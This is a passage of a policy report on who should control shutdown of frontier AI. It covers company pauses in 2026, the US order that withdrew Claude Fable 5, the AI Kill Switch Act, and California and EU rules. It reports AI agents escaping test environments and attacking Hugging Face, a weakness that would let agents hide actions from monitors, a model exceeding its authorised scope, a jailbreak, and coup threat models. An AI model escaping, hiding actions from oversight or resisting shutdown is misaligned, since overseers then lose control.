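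The trustees can therefore choose the people who would decide whether to stop a model, and Anthropic says that they also advise the company's leaders. But if the trustees saw a danger that the directors were ignoring, they would have to persuade or replace the directors and then wait for the board to act. That is far too slow for an agent that is already attacking someone, though it could work against a slower problem, such as a company that keeps cutting its safety budget.

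Some people doubt that the Trust has even this much power. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the 2023 announcement did not say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees powerless in practice, even if nobody intended this, because their purpose is to resist people with huge sums at stake. The post also cites OpenAI as a warning against trusting the organisation chart. The Trust has at least appointed a director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent. But an appointment that the company welcomes is little evidence of what would happen in a conflict, and the Trust has never publicly overruled Anthropic's management on safety.

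### The pauses of 2026

In practice, management has made most of the decisions to stop, and has also decided when not to promise a stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

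In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The stricter security rules caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

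The second pause followed the September incident in which a research model reached an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and suspended most internal use of them. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. Late in September it had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

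So companies can stop for longer than a few minutes, but OpenAI alone chose when to restart, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was ready. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

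Embedded evaluators might make such checks routine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reports. An embedded evaluator could notice a danger that an outsider would miss, and could judge it without relying on management's summary. But unless she has the right to order a stop, she still has to convince the people who run the company.

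On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already has such a committee, so the auditor may be the bigger change for it. The Associated Press describes the accord as a promise to "self-police". It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

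### The case for leaving the switch with the company

The developer controls the computers, so it can stop a model without a court order or outside help finding the machines. It also has the logs and the staff who trained the model, and it can pause one part of the work while the rest continues. In August OpenAI halted some workloads and let others run once it had assessed them individually. An official with an order to shut down the whole model could not easily have been so selective and would have caused more false stops.

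However, having access to information doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. This weakens the claim that the developer knows best, but it doesn't make anyone else a better holder, since a regulator would have known even less. It is more reasonable for the company to keep the means to stop its models, and for somebody else to also have the information and the right to order a stop.

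### When stopping costs money

The main objection to leaving the decision to the company is that it pays for a stop and other people get much of the benefit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a pause that would remove this risk costs the company $200 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so the pause is worth it. But if the company would have to pay for only 20% of the damage, its own expected loss is $100 million, and it saves money by carrying on. In general, a company that looks only at its accounts will pause if

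s × p × H > L,

where p is the probability of the harm, H its size, s the share of it that falls on the company, and L the cost of the pause. With these invented figures, the company would have to bear more than 40% of the damage before it paused.

Competition makes this harder, even for a company that cares about everybody. If rivals are about to build equally dangerous systems, one company's pause may remove only 30% of the risk. The expected benefit to the world then falls to $150 million, less than the pause costs. This is presumably the reasoning behind Anthropic's new condition, and it has some merit. But every company without a clear lead can make the same argument at the same time, and then nobody pauses. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

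Defenders of company control can cite the pauses as evidence. OpenAI accepted delays that no law required, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The August pause is only moderately good evidence, because it followed an attack known across the industry, and carrying on as before would also have been bad for business. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case, because the problem appeared in OpenAI's own tests and the company could have released the model anyway. But a model that ignores its limits might also have driven customers away. A harder test of company control would be a model that customers love but that is dangerous mainly to other people.

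Several remedies address different parts of the inequality. Liability raises s by making the company bear more of the damage. An agreement among the companies to pause together, which Amodei also called for, would remove the fear that a rival will take the lead. OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general forbid the directors to consider L, at least as far as it means shareholders' money, when they decide about safety. It is hard to check whether directors obey this rule, since they could always describe a commercial decision as good for the mission.

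### A few insiders with a powerful AI

The other objection would apply even if the company had no competitors. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power over a country. A would-be dictator has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop him if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do their work, their refusal will no longer stop him.

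Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI workforces loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model, which then passes it on to later models or carries it into the army or the government. Or a small group could keep for itself the systems best at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. In each case the people at the top of an AI company are well placed, because they decide how to train the strongest models and who may use them.

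An off-switch held by the same few people would be no protection, since they would have no reason to use it against themselves. The staff revolt of 2023 was bad for oversight because it defeated a board that had the right to dismiss its chief executive. But it also showed that OpenAI's leaders could do very little without their employees, which would have restrained a chief executive who attempted something monstrous. If AI did most of the employees' work, the company would carry on even if 747 people threatened to leave.

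People inside OpenAI have had similar worries. Altman testified that he and the other founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI readiness team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, testified that the team had been particularly concerned about a few companies controlling too much AI capability.

Such a coup is speculative. No one has carried one out, and it would take systems that can replace far more people than today's can, as well as armed forces that fail to prevent it. That is a fair reason to doubt the timing but a weaker reason to wait, because after a successful coup there might be nobody left with the power to correct the mistake. Moving the switch to a government could make things worse, since a government already has an army and a police force. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people who might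 attempt a coup. They propose that companies and governments share access to the most dangerous capabilities among several parties, publish rules against helping with a coup and train models to follow them, and let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties.

Their argument also suggests a way to divide control of the off-switch. A person who can only stop an AI cannot use it to take over a country, so letting a regulator or a safety committee order a stop is much less dangerous than letting either one run the model. The exception is a holder that can switch off everyone else's AI while its own stays on, which a government with its own military AI might be able to do but a part-time committee could not.

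## The June 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release, and the public could not use them again for almost three weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that no government had ever done this to a generally available model. Anthropic complied within hours. The dispute since then has been about whether officials had a good enough reason.

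### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that use it for defence. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general release. A source close to the company said the government had known about the launch and had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

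Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

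The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. Dario Amodei realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline, and he rang Lutnick that evening. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

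### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick had told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He had not formally ordered a shutdown. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a German engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Berlin. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

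The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues that officials wanted the models offline for all users and chose export controls because they were the quickest option. He finds no American law that clearly lets the government recall an AI model from domestic users. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop.

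If Christakis is right, the worldwide stop happened only because Anthropic's customer records didn't distinguish Americans from foreigners. If they had, the company could have complied with the letter while still serving Americans, and Lutnick would not have achieved his goal.

Even the government's power over foreigners' access is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet he applied it to all foreigners. The Commerce Department had also long held that using software remotely is not an export, and Fable's customers receive its answers but not its weights. Legion LegalTech,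 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle whether it had that power.

### What officials feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the order before a House committee. He testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

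*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a fuller account that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, posted on X. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

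Officials may also have been worried about who already had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor, the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. If these reports are right, the jailbreak was only part of the government's reason, and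 showing that it was harmless would not have resolved the concerns about access.

### Whether the jailbreak was serious

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

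Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to see the document that had caused the alarm as misleading.

The comparison shows that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 would have been of little use to an attacker, but it doesn't rule out that they could have got more. Anthropic's filters deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and the company says the jailbreak unlocked only some of these. Whether that is true is the central factual question, and the government has not published the evidence that would let outsiders answer it.

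Anthropic also objected that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model with a narrow one would stop almost all new releases. If nearly all models have narrow jailbreaks, finding one is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. To use invented numbers, suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that testers find a narrow jailbreak in 99% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones. Finding one then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 10.4%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be much stronger evidence. If testers found one in half of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones, finding one would raise the chance from 10% to 74%. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

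The order also raises the question of why the government acted only against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. That distinction is reasonable only if the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's special abilities, and not just to output that GPT-5.5 would also have produced.

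### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had found the company's first changes inadequate and demanded more. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since very strong safeguards may still fall short of what the NSA wants.

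Claude Fable 5's return doesn't show who was right about the original danger, because a company losing customers every day has good reason to fix even a trivial fault if the government asks. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Kessler told Congress that AI developers now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate with the government's voluntary testing scheme. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process, which Congress has not yet passed.

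### The four-part test

The government needed help to notice the problem. Amazon found the jailbreak within two days of the launch, after Anthropic, government testers and outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. The finding reached the Treasury secretary partly because Jassy happened to be talking to the White House. A university researcher who found the same jailbreak might have waited weeks for anyone senior to read about it.

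Officials decided in about a day because Lutnick could act at the president's direction without other agencies' consent. His order applied "until further notice". If it had instead expired after a week unless officials set out their evidence in writing, they could still have acted on the Friday, but they would then have had to answer Anthropic's comparison with other models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) makes the related complaint that the United States has neither a standard way to evaluate such risks nor proportionate remedies for them.

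The stop took effect less than five hours after the letter arrived. It was about as easy as a stop can be, because Fable 5 did nothing to prevent it, the weights were on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and the company obeyed. Officials were worried about what people might do with the model, so cutting off their access was enough. The letter would not have stopped anyone from running a stolen copy of the weights. And an agent that was already breaking into other companies' systems could have done serious harm in five hours.

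### One government's switch for the whole world

People outside the United States lost the models without warning, and their governments had no say. The stop was meant to prevent cyberattacks but may have made some of them easier, because, as Christakis points out, European banks and hospitals can use a model like Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. Customers also had little chance of compensation. British lawyers writing for Mondaq note that Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exempt it from liability for customers' losses. They add that hosting a model in Britain would not prevent a shutdown, because its developer could still switch it off from abroad.

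French politicians who rarely agree all treated the order as a warning. The far-right leader Jordan Bardella called for supporting the French developer Mistral, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Christakis thinks it is a mistake to call the order a kill switch aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He still finds it troubling that one government could withdraw them from everyone on evidence it had not disclosed.

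His argument is convincing for the first two weeks. But the 26 June letter restored Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, while Anthropic's partners abroad were still waiting for it when Fable 5 returned. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then he was choosing who could use one of the world's best tools for attacking and defending computers, which is a much greater power than being able to switch off a dangerous system.

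One argument for letting Washington act alone in an emergency is that cyberattacks cross borders, so a justified stop would also protect people in Europe. Another is that consulting a dozen allies would have taken longer than a Friday afternoon. But when one government holds the off-switch, everyone is affected if it wrongly stops a model or wrongly leaves one running. If American officials had left a dangerous model running, another government could have blocked it at home but could not have ordered Anthropic to stop running it on American servers.

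The United States may also lose some of this power by using it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop alternatives. A hospital that switches to a model developed and hosted outside the United States no longer has to worry that the Commerce Department will cut off its access. But if that model turns out to be dangerous, the department may have no company it can order to take it offline.

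## The AI Kill Switch Act and the rules proposed or in force in California and the EU

The US government used export rules against Fable 5 because no American law clearly let officials recall a dangerous AI model. Members of Congress and officials in California have since proposed such a power. The European Union already has one, but it is slow and reaches only the European market.

### Which companies would need a kill switch

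The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep a working off-switch and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in Congress in July 2026 as H.R. 9917.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at the market price for renting it in the cloud. A developer therefore can't claim a lower cost because its own chips were cheap. The company must also run the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' earnings.

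These conditions leave out a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. They also seem to leave out a developer that publishes its model's weights but does not host the model, although giving that developer an off-switch would do little good. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year, so the thresholds could change. Once a company qualifies, its duties seem to extend to its unreleased models, because a system's development cost alone determines whether it is covered.

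A covered company would need the technical means to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. In writing the detailed rules, the secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model's output, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last step could let a hospital, for example, keep using an older model instead of having none.

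The rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the government would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies might have to build the switch before they see the official advice on how to build it. The bill also doesn't require them to test the switch before an emergency. A drill would find the sort of fault seen in OpenAI's September incident, when a run that staff expected to stop by itself kept going.

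### What counts as an incident

The secretary can order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
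- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. One example is a system that gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the item about deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. So it could count as an incident if a coding agent hides a failed test from a monitoring program or rewrites its own rules to finish a routine task. But the bill requires the secretary's order to be proportionate, so it wouldn't justify shutting down a whole company over a hidden test failure.

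The definition is narrow in requiring that the incident has already happened. The secretary could not order a stop on evidence that a model was likely to kill people next week, unless the model had already hidden something or escaped control. The jailbreak of Fable 5 probably wouldn't have qualified, since the fear was about what people might do with the model. But the bill leaves the export rules in place, so the Commerce Department could presumably use them the same way again.

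### Why the July attack might not have counted

The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced the bill, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

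OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the whole episode was part of the test. If they were right, the bill would not have required the company to report the episode or allowed the secretary to order a stop. The government's lawyers could have replied that breaking into another company's systems is not structured testing, even if the model was being tested beforehand. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports the government's argument, but it does not define "other structured testing".

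Some exclusion for tests is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown to study the behaviour, and a company that had to report every such result might run fewer tests. The drafters could keep this protection and still cover the July attack by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

The text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, before the attack was public, which makes the mismatch less surprising. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The sponsors still introduced the bill without closing the gap that the attack had exposed.

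### Consultation is not a second key

Before ordering a stop, the secretary of homeland security must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need the agreement of either. If the secretary of homeland security refuses to order a stop, the other two cannot order one under this bill.

If each official judges as well as each of the five holders in the earlier example did at first, a secretary deciding alone would stop 60% of real dangers and halt the system in 5% of safe cases. If any one of the three officials could order a stop, and they judged independently, they would stop 94% of real dangers and halt the system in 14% of safe cases. If all three had to agree, they would stop only 22% of real dangers.

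Consultation can still improve the secretary's judgement. The director of national intelligence may have evidence that nobody at homeland security has seen, such as an intercepted message about a stolen model. But consultation adds very little if all three officials read the same briefing from the developer.

### Appeals and fines

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

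Keeping the order in force while the company appeals is right for an emergency, since a dangerous model could do a lot of harm during a week of argument. But it also makes a mistaken order more damaging, and the official who reconsiders the order is the one who gave it. The order has no expiry date. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. Only the company gets these rights of appeal, so they would not help a customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order.

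A company that breaks the ordinary rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defies an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion. The richer company might decide that paying is cheaper than stopping. The secretary could then ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

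The bill also has a loophole for faulty switches. A failure to comply that is caused by a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a broken reporting form but much less so for an off-switch that fails during an attack, and the text does not distinguish between them.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The House bill was introduced on 23 July, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives, which lists no later version. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discussed three emergency shutdown proposals from California and Congress and noted that none had become law. If the current Congress does not pass the House bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

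Members of both parties have proposed kill-switch bills that would make developers keep the ability to suspend their products, but some Senate Republicans are opposed, according to USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further with a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In Lawfare, Frazier cites their bill and a September poll in which half of American adults said that development should pause. A pause would stop development without anyone having to find an incident first, whereas H.R. 9917 lets a model run until the secretary finds one.

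### From the vetoed SB 1047 to California's new report

California considered a kill-switch law two years earlier. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." H.R. 9917 would apply later, because a company has no duties under it until it has earned $500 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1047 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee their development.

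Several of the largest AI developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed a compromise, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The reporting rule covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), so an agent can break into a company's computers without triggering a report.

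In September 2026, after that summer's AI break-ins, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies to reconsider some of what he had vetoed. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that he asked whether a kill switch was technically feasible and whether independent experts could keep checking that it worked. The order did not require a kill switch.

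*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November report by California's Government Operations Agency, recommends that state officials be able to order an immediate halt to an AI model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical rules for AI. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it until then. After each order, the emergency services office would investigate what happened and update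 its guidance.

This improves on H.R. 9917 because officials could act before anyone had died and would have to restore the model when the danger was over. However, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain its own system. That lets the company, which knows its system better, act first, but if officials must wait for a refusal, an agent that spreads in minutes may have escaped before the company decides.

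The report covers how officials would find out about a danger more fully than the federal bill does. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, rather than the 15 days allowed under California law and proposed in H.R. 9917. Licensed auditors would test models throughout their development and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state might also assign the auditors, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

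A 48-hour deadline helps only if the company knows what has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Independent auditors inside the company might have noticed sooner.

Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, which H.R. 9917 does not require. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Unlike an emergency order, a cap would already be in force when the danger appeared. The state would need to know how much of its research a company had automated, so the report recommends that developers disclose the computing power they use for automated research.

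None of this is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Any such law would probably face a court challenge over whether one state may switch off a model that people use nationwide.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) gives an off-switch to the person who works with an AI system day to day. The article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants or grade students. The provider must design the system so that a person can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

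Besides being able to press the button, the person must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, reverse or ignore its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence outweighs it. These abilities matter because a recruiter who always agrees with the software will never press the button. But a law can only require the provider to make good judgement possible, and can't make the recruiter disagree when the software is wrong.

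Article 14 has its own two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching a face in a crowd. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate.

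A two-person rule makes sense here because both reviewers must agree before anyone acts against the person in the picture. If one reviewer is absent or unsure, nothing happens to that person. Suppose each reviewer confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of them, but if both trust the software's score, the figure stays close to 10%.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

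### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 is closer to the American proposals. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". If the Commission's own evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU, it can also request measures to reduce that risk.

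A provider that does not comply with the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum fine under H.R. 9917.

The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This could work well for a model that gives dangerous advice about chemistry, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking a bank. Withdrawing the model from the European market would not stop the attack either if the agent were running on servers in Texas.

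The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. As with H.R. 9917, lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers an escape from a laboratory.

| | H.R. 9917 | California's proposal | EU Article 14 | EU Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Secretary of homeland security | State officials | The person overseeing the system | European Commission |
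| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | The overseer's own judgement | A stop is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Evidence needed | The secretary's determination, after consultation | Compelling evidence | None specified | None specified for withdrawal; an evaluation for measures against systemic risk |
| Speed | Order binds at once; no deadline for making it | Order binds at once | Immediate | No deadline; dialogue may come first |
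| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours; court within 60 days; order stays in force | Court can suspend the order | None needed | EU courts |
| Status | Introduced, not passed | Recommendation | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Applies since August 2026 |

### Whether a government switch would be too slow

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about fast attacks, because someone has to report the incident, the secretary has to consult two colleagues, and the company then has to act.

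The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a harder scenario, in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and locked its controllers out by changing the passwords on its own servers. An order to the company would achieve nothing if the company had lost control of its machines.

Besides letting the secretary order a shutdown, H.R. 9917 would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability at all times. A company could use its switch in seconds without waiting for the secretary, just as refinery operators can use an emergency shutdown system without a minister's permission. An AI might change the passwords needed to shut it down, so the bill would be stronger if it required companies to build a switch that the AI can't reach and to test it.

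### Whether a minimum standard would make companies less careful

Thierer also worries that companies would do only what the government's standard requires, when they might otherwise compete on safety. Reason compares the bill with American drone regulation, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for the country's lack of a commercial drone industry.

The comparison with drones is weak, because H.R. 9917 does not require approval before a company releases a model. A company with a working switch could operate as before until something went wrong. The worry about a false baseline is stronger, particularly if companies can satisfy the rule on paper. But competition on safety did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, and a minimum standard would at least bind companies that would not otherwise compete on safety.

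### Emergency powers before the emergency

Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. This is a serious objection to a power that one official can use on broad grounds and with no expiry date. A secretary who disliked a company could probably justify using the power by finding an agent that had hidden something from a monitoring program.

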